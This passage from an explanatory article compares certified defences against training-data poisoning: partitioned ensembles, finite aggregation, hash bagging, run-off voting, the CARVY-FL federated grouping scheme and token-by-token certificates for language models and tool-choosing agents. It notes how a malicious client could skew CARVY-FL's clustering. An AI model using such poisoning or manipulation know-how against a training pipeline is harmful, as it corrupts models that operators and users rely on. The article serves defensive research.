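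This advantage applies to insertions and deletions. Ten altered images count as 20 changes for the disjoint groups, so their certified accuracy against ten alterations is 34 percent, and they may no longer be ahead. Bagging did better on MNIST, where it certified 91.1 percent of the test set against 100 altered images, compared with 86.5 percent for 1,200 disjoint groups, although the experiments used different numbers of examples per sub-model.

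### Getting more from the groups

*Finite aggregation*, which Wang and colleagues introduce in the same paper, lets each example contribute to several sub-models. It splits the data into N·d parts instead of N groups and trains N·d sub-models on d parts each. Each sub-model is trained on as much data as before, and one poisoned example still affects 1/N of the votes. The certificate improves because it takes into account how the affected sub-models voted. If half of their votes already went to z, the attacker can reduce y's lead by only half as much as if all of them had gone to y. Summing the reductions from the m most damaging parts gives a certificate with no sampling error. With N at 50 and d at 32, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 against ten insertions or deletions rose from 46.4 to 50.3 percent, but the ensemble had 1,600 sub-models instead of 50. As d approaches infinity, the ensemble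 becomes the random one in which each example enters a subset independently.

Chen and colleagues propose *hash bagging*, a simpler way to have more sub-models than a single grouping allows, which repeats the grouping with different hash functions. Five groupings of 1,000 phones into 100 groups of ten give 500 sub-models, with every phone in exactly five. An attacker who knows the groups needs at least 50 phones to reach half of the votes, compared with about 28 for a typical random draw. But for a unanimous vote, the guaranteed size is 49, which a single grouping also gives with a fifth of the training.

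*Run-off election*, which Rezaei and colleagues proposed in 2023, adds a second vote between the two labels with the most votes. Each existing sub-model votes for whichever of the two it scores higher. Suppose 20 sub-models cast nine votes for y, five for z and six for other labels. If those six score y above z, y's lead grows from 9 to 5 to 15 to 5. The certificate must also rule out attacks that push y out of the top two. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) tests this method on language models with 20 groups of training data. Against nine poisoned examples, the run-off raised the share of prompts whose first output token (a word or part of a word) provably stayed the same from 46 to 62 percent for OLMo-1B, and from 10 to 42 percent for Gemma2-2B.

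### Clients that hold different classes

Hashing works less well when each client has examples of only a few labels, because a group may contain no examples of some labels. In *CARVY-FL*, Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) tested this with 100 clients, each holding images from only one of five pairs of digits.

CARVY-FL tries to put one client of each kind in every group. Each client first trains a common starting model for one pass over its data and sends the resulting model update to the server. Clients with the same digits tend to produce similar updates, so the server can cluster them without seeing their data. It then forms each group from one client per cluster.

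With 50 training images per client on MNIST, CARVY-FL and hashing both had an accuracy of about 90 percent without an attack. Certified accuracy stayed above 60 percent for up to three malicious clients with hashing and up to nine with CARVY-FL, which is almost half the number of groups (20). Grouping similar clients together instead reduced accuracy without an attack to 27 percent, because no sub-model learned to distinguish all the digits.

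The certificate assumes that the groups are already fixed, but CARVY-FL forms them from information that clients send. Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious client could manipulate its adjustment to influence which cluster it joins. This could also move honest clients to other groups, in which case one malicious client might change more than one vote. Assigning groups by a hash of the user ID does not have this weakness. Even without an attacker, the clustering on Fashion-MNIST produced 25 groups instead of 20 in one of ten trials at two of the four data sizes.

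### Certificates for generated text

Each token in a language model's answer depends on the tokens before it, so if an attacker changes the third token, a certificate for the tenth no longer applies. Ghitu and Wicker (February 2026) train one model per group and have all the models vote on each token before moving on to the next. The certificate for the whole answer is then the smallest of its tokens' certificates.

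They also certify that an attacker cannot produce a particular harmful answer, which is often easier than certifying that the prediction stays the same. Suppose 20 models cast ten votes for answer A, six for B, four for C and none for the harmful answer H. Changing two votes from A to B creates a tie, so the certificate that A wins covers only one poisoned example. For H to win, the attacker must change at least six votes, five from A and one from B, so the certificate against H covers five poisoned examples.

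In their largest test, they divided 50,000 training examples into 500 groups of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of a one-billion-parameter model on each group to choose software tools for an AI agent. The median certified size was 248, meaning that an attacker would need at least 249 insertions or deletions to cause a different valid tool call. The ensemble chose the right tool 67 percent of the time, compared with 40 percent for the model before fine-tuning. Running all 500 models in turn on one graphics processor took 150 seconds per response, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model.

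Guarantees that the answer won't change at all cover much less text. With 20 groups, OLMo-1B's answers were certified for an average of about six tokens against one poisoned example, and half a token against nine. These certificates cover poisoning of the fine-tuning data, but not of the pretrained model that every group shares.

### When to use each approach

The amount of data needed to train a sub-model largely determines how many disjoint groups are possible. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the largest number of poisoned examples any method can withstand is roughly the dataset's size divided by the number of examples needed to learn the task. If this is true, training the most data-efficient learner on disjoint groups is within a constant factor of the best possible defence. Improving how well sub-models learn from small datasets would then help more than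 improving how their votes are combined.

Disjoint groups are the better default for most ensembles that train a new model for each vote. They are also safer if the attacker may learn the grouping, or if the operator cannot accept any probability of a wrong certificate. Because there is no alpha to divide among inputs, the operator can certify any number of predictions, which Wang and colleagues note is an advantage for online services.

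Random subsets make sense when the operator can train many more sub-models than disjoint groups would provide, and the attacker does not know which subsets were drawn. With ten phones per sub-model, 500 random subsets certify a unanimous vote against 60 phones, compared with 49 for 100 disjoint groups. But the random subsets take five times as much training, and if only 90 percent of the sub-models agree, they certify the vote against 36 phones, compared with 39 for the disjoint groups. At that level of agreement, a clear advantage requires several thousand random subsets, and 10,000 of them certify the vote against 47 phones.

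Extra votes take much less computation when each ensemble member votes on part of an input. A 21-word sentence makes only five disjoint groups of about four words, so a unanimous vote certifies the prediction against two altered words, whereas a unanimous vote over all four-word subsets certifies it against three. For longer texts, sampling is a reasonable choice if the operator can accept a small probability of error.
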